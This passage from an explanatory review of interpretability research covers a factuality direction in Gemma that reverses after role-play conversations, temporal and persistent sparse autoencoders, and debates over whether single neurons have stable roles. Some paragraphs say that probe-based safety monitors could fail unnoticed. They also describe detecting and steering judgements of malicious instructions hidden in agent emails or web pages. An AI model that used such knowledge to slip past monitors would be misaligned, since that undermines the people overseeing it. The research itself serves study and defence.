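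where φ is an answer's score on the direction and the sum runs over the questions q. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall.

For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. False answers now scored as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

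| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal appeared in all the later layers, starting about a third of the way through the model, where true and false answers first became reliably separable. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B, from another company, but it answered the questions about consciousness too poorly for the researchers to test the longer conversations.

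Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations had much less effect when the user asked for a story and the model wrote one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation about consciousness did.

In another conversation, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between the two sides. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back towards true answers. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as the model playing a role rather than a deeper change in its knowledge.

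### What the reversal could mean

Researchers may have misidentified the direction's meaning from the start. Suppose an answer's activations contain two signals. The first has size 1 and is positive if the answer is true. The second has size 2 and is positive if the character the model is playing would consider it true. With general facts the two signals always agree, even on opposite day, because the speaker still knows the truth while saying the reverse. Regularized regression cannot separate them, so it weights them in proportion to their size, 1 to 2.

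A true answer then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. After the chakras conversation, the character would reject true answers about chakras, so the second signal is negative and their score falls to 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. The score for general facts remains 5 because the character still accepts them. The margin therefore reverses only for the chakra questions, although neither signal has changed its meaning. This is the same kind of regression error as in the earlier two-pixel cell example, where the stimuli never varied the pixels independently.

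This explanation fits the weak effect of stories and the swings during the argument, but nobody has shown that Gemma has two such signals. Researchers could test it by fitting a direction to many conversations in which the truth and the character's views conflict, then applying it to a new conversation. If the new direction picked out true answers throughout, the old one would have been a poor estimate. If every direction fitted this way failed on new conversations, the model might represent truth differently in different contexts.

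Lampinen and colleagues had measured the original direction after the answer was already in the text, so they could not easily test whether it affected the answer. They therefore fitted a second direction at the token just before the answer and used it to steer the model towards "yes". With no earlier conversation, this worked for both sets of questions. The same steering still had roughly the intended effect after the consciousness conversation, but it made the model more likely to say "no" after the chakras conversation.

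A safety monitor that relied on a direction like this could fail unnoticed, since it would still work on general facts. It is unclear how often that would happen, because the study covers only a few conversations, chosen to produce dramatic changes, and does not identify the mechanism. Asking the test question may also have changed the role the model was playing.

### Activations that change over a text

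Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs are poorly suited to activations that depend on context. A signal is stationary if its statistics are the same at every point in time. They found that the activations of two language models processing ordinary text were not stationary. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and their correlations with earlier activations also varied with position. An artificial stationary signal made for comparison did not show these changes. In the language models, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current activation vector.

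An SAE is trained to minimize

Σ |x_t − Dz_t|² + λR(z_t)

where x_t is the activation vector at token t, D is the dictionary, z_t lists how active each feature is, and R penalizes the use of many features. Lubana and colleagues read the penalty as a statement about probability. Adding up penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities of the form exp(−λR(z_t)), one for each token. This amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the typical number of active features never changes.

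If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use fewer features at a time than the number of dimensions in which activations vary, a smooth change in the activations can make it switch features abruptly. Suppose an activation vector has a fixed length but can point in any direction on a plane. The SAE has a feature every 10 degrees and can use only one at a time. As a story unfolds, the vector turns slowly from 44 to 46 degrees. The SAE switches from its 40-degree feature to its 50-degree feature, although the activations have hardly changed. A researcher looking only at the features might conclude that a new concept had appeared.

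Lubana and colleagues proposed an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation vector into a part that attention can predict from earlier activations and a sparse part that is new. This resembles predictive coding in the retina, where a circuit subtracts predictable input. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing half of the model's activations, compared with at most 0.37 for the ordinary SAEs.

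They also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by their ordinary SAE features gave the misleading reading, with "old man" as a phrase, while grouping them by the predictable part gave the correct one. "Man" is spelled the same as a noun or a verb, so its role has to come from the context.

A feature's activation can vary over a text without its meaning changing. A feature for chess could be inactive for 500 tokens and then active for the next 500. Its activation would be far from stationary, but its role would be the same throughout. The independence assumption is also only a preference built into the training, so a trained SAE can still have features that stay active over long stretches if they fit the model's activations.

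### Features with different timescales

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found signs of such persistence in ordinary SAEs. After a feature became active, later activations still pointed partly in its direction. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made by joining sentences from different documents. The control keeps the grammar within each sentence but removes the common topic, so the extra persistence must depend on the document as a whole.

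They then gave each feature a memory of its own:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's new activity at token t, h(t) is the value used to reconstruct the model's activations, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. The effect of a burst of activity halves with every token if λ is 0.5, and takes about 69 tokens to halve if λ is 0.99.

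Most features had short memories, but a few had long ones, and the slowest tracked the subject of a text. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects, a simple classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

Slow features scored lower on a standard labelling test, in which a language model describes a feature from its strongest examples and then predicts its activity in other text. In Gemma 2 2B, slow features averaged 0.79 and fast ones 0.89. A poor label may reflect the method more than the unit, because the strongest examples are less informative about a unit whose activity depends on a topic spread over several paragraphs than about one that responds to the current word.

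Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features have a consistent effect on output. They gave Gemma records of AI agents at work, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. A classifier trained on slow features at the end of the suspicious passage still detected the instruction hundreds of tokens later, while one trained on fast features performed close to chance. Steering along a direction built from slow features shifted Gemma's judgement of whether an instruction had been planted, and the shift was as intended at every distance tested. Steering along directions from ordinary SAEs had either a small effect or the opposite of the intended one.

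### The case for stable neurons

Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated roles. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, calling them poles. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

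On this view, inputs that look unrelated often have a connection the researcher missed. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, which responds to the Titanic, appeared to have several unrelated roles. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the labelling tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

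Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

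The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that produced and used them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some had several unrelated roles. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

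Tigges and colleagues found that neurons matter most when their activation is strong, which is also when the descriptions work best. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. To stay within the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it had to keep about twenty times as many. Larger models may therefore be harder to describe in full, even if each neuron is simple.

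*Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds less support for the idea that a neuron has a single role. Even neurons strongly associated with one concept responded to others, though each concept tended to produce its own range of activation. The disagreement arises partly because a researcher who looks only at a neuron's strongest range would find one role, while one who looks at every range would find several.

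*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Top examples from a computing corpus and a religious corpus would give this neuron two unrelated labels, but its effect on the output would give it the same label in both.

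In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These results are good evidence that neurons have stable roles on the output side. The problem on the input side remains, because a neuron that adds one concept may do so in contexts that no short description covers.

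These findings are compatible with the reversal in Gemma. The factuality direction was a combination of many coordinates that a regression had chosen from a narrow set of questions, whereas a neuron is a component of the model itself. Each neuron could keep a single role while the combined effect on the direction reversed, because different neurons became active as the conversation went on. A neuron with one role in ordinary text might also behave differently in a rare kind of conversation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, including those outside the training data. Measuring the same neurons during the chakras conversation would test their stability more severely than another large sample of web text.

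### The brain and the model compared

The four explanations for a shifting receptive field all have some counterpart in a language model, but they do not carry the same weight.

| Explanation | In the brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased estimate | Regression on natural scenes can give a cell a false filter | Top examples from one corpus, or a direction fitted to a narrow set of questions, can give a unit a false label |
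| Fixed nonlinear rule | Borst and colleagues' motion detector seems to adapt although its parameters are constant | Fixed weights compute every activation from the text, so a fixed rule underlies every effect of context |
| Fast gain control | The activity of many cells divides a cell's response over a short time window | Normalization layers divide the vector at each token by its overall size |
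| Slow adaptation | Transmitter stores, synapses or baseline voltages change over seconds or minutes | No weight changes, but the model can use earlier tokens for as long as they remain in the context |

The analogy holds best for measurement. In both fields, a description that works on one set of inputs can fail on another because the inputs varied too little or the description was too simple. The general-fact questions serve the same purpose as the shared probe that Hosoya and colleagues showed the retina after each environment. The same questions are used before and after the conversation, so a change in scores could not come from different questions.

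A single unit has no equivalent of slow adaptation, since the same input vector always gives the same activation. The case is less clear for the model as a whole, because while it runs it usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these affect its response to later ones. This fits the strict definition of adaptation as a change of internal state, and it resembles Ozuysal and Baccus's model of the retina, in which the contents of a store change while the constants stay the same.

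However, the model could recompute everything in the stored results from the text. Deleting the conversation removes its effect at once, and replaying it brings the effect back. A retinal cell needs time to recover, at a rate set by its chemistry, but for a language model an hour's pause between two messages changes nothing. A single exchange, however, moved Gemma's margin on chakra questions much of the way back.

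Experimenters know that a language model's weights don't change between contexts, so they don't have to infer whether the unit itself has changed, as retina researchers must do from a slow drift in a cell's responses. They can test a unit's label directly by writing it from some contexts and using it to predict the unit's activity and its effect on output in others.
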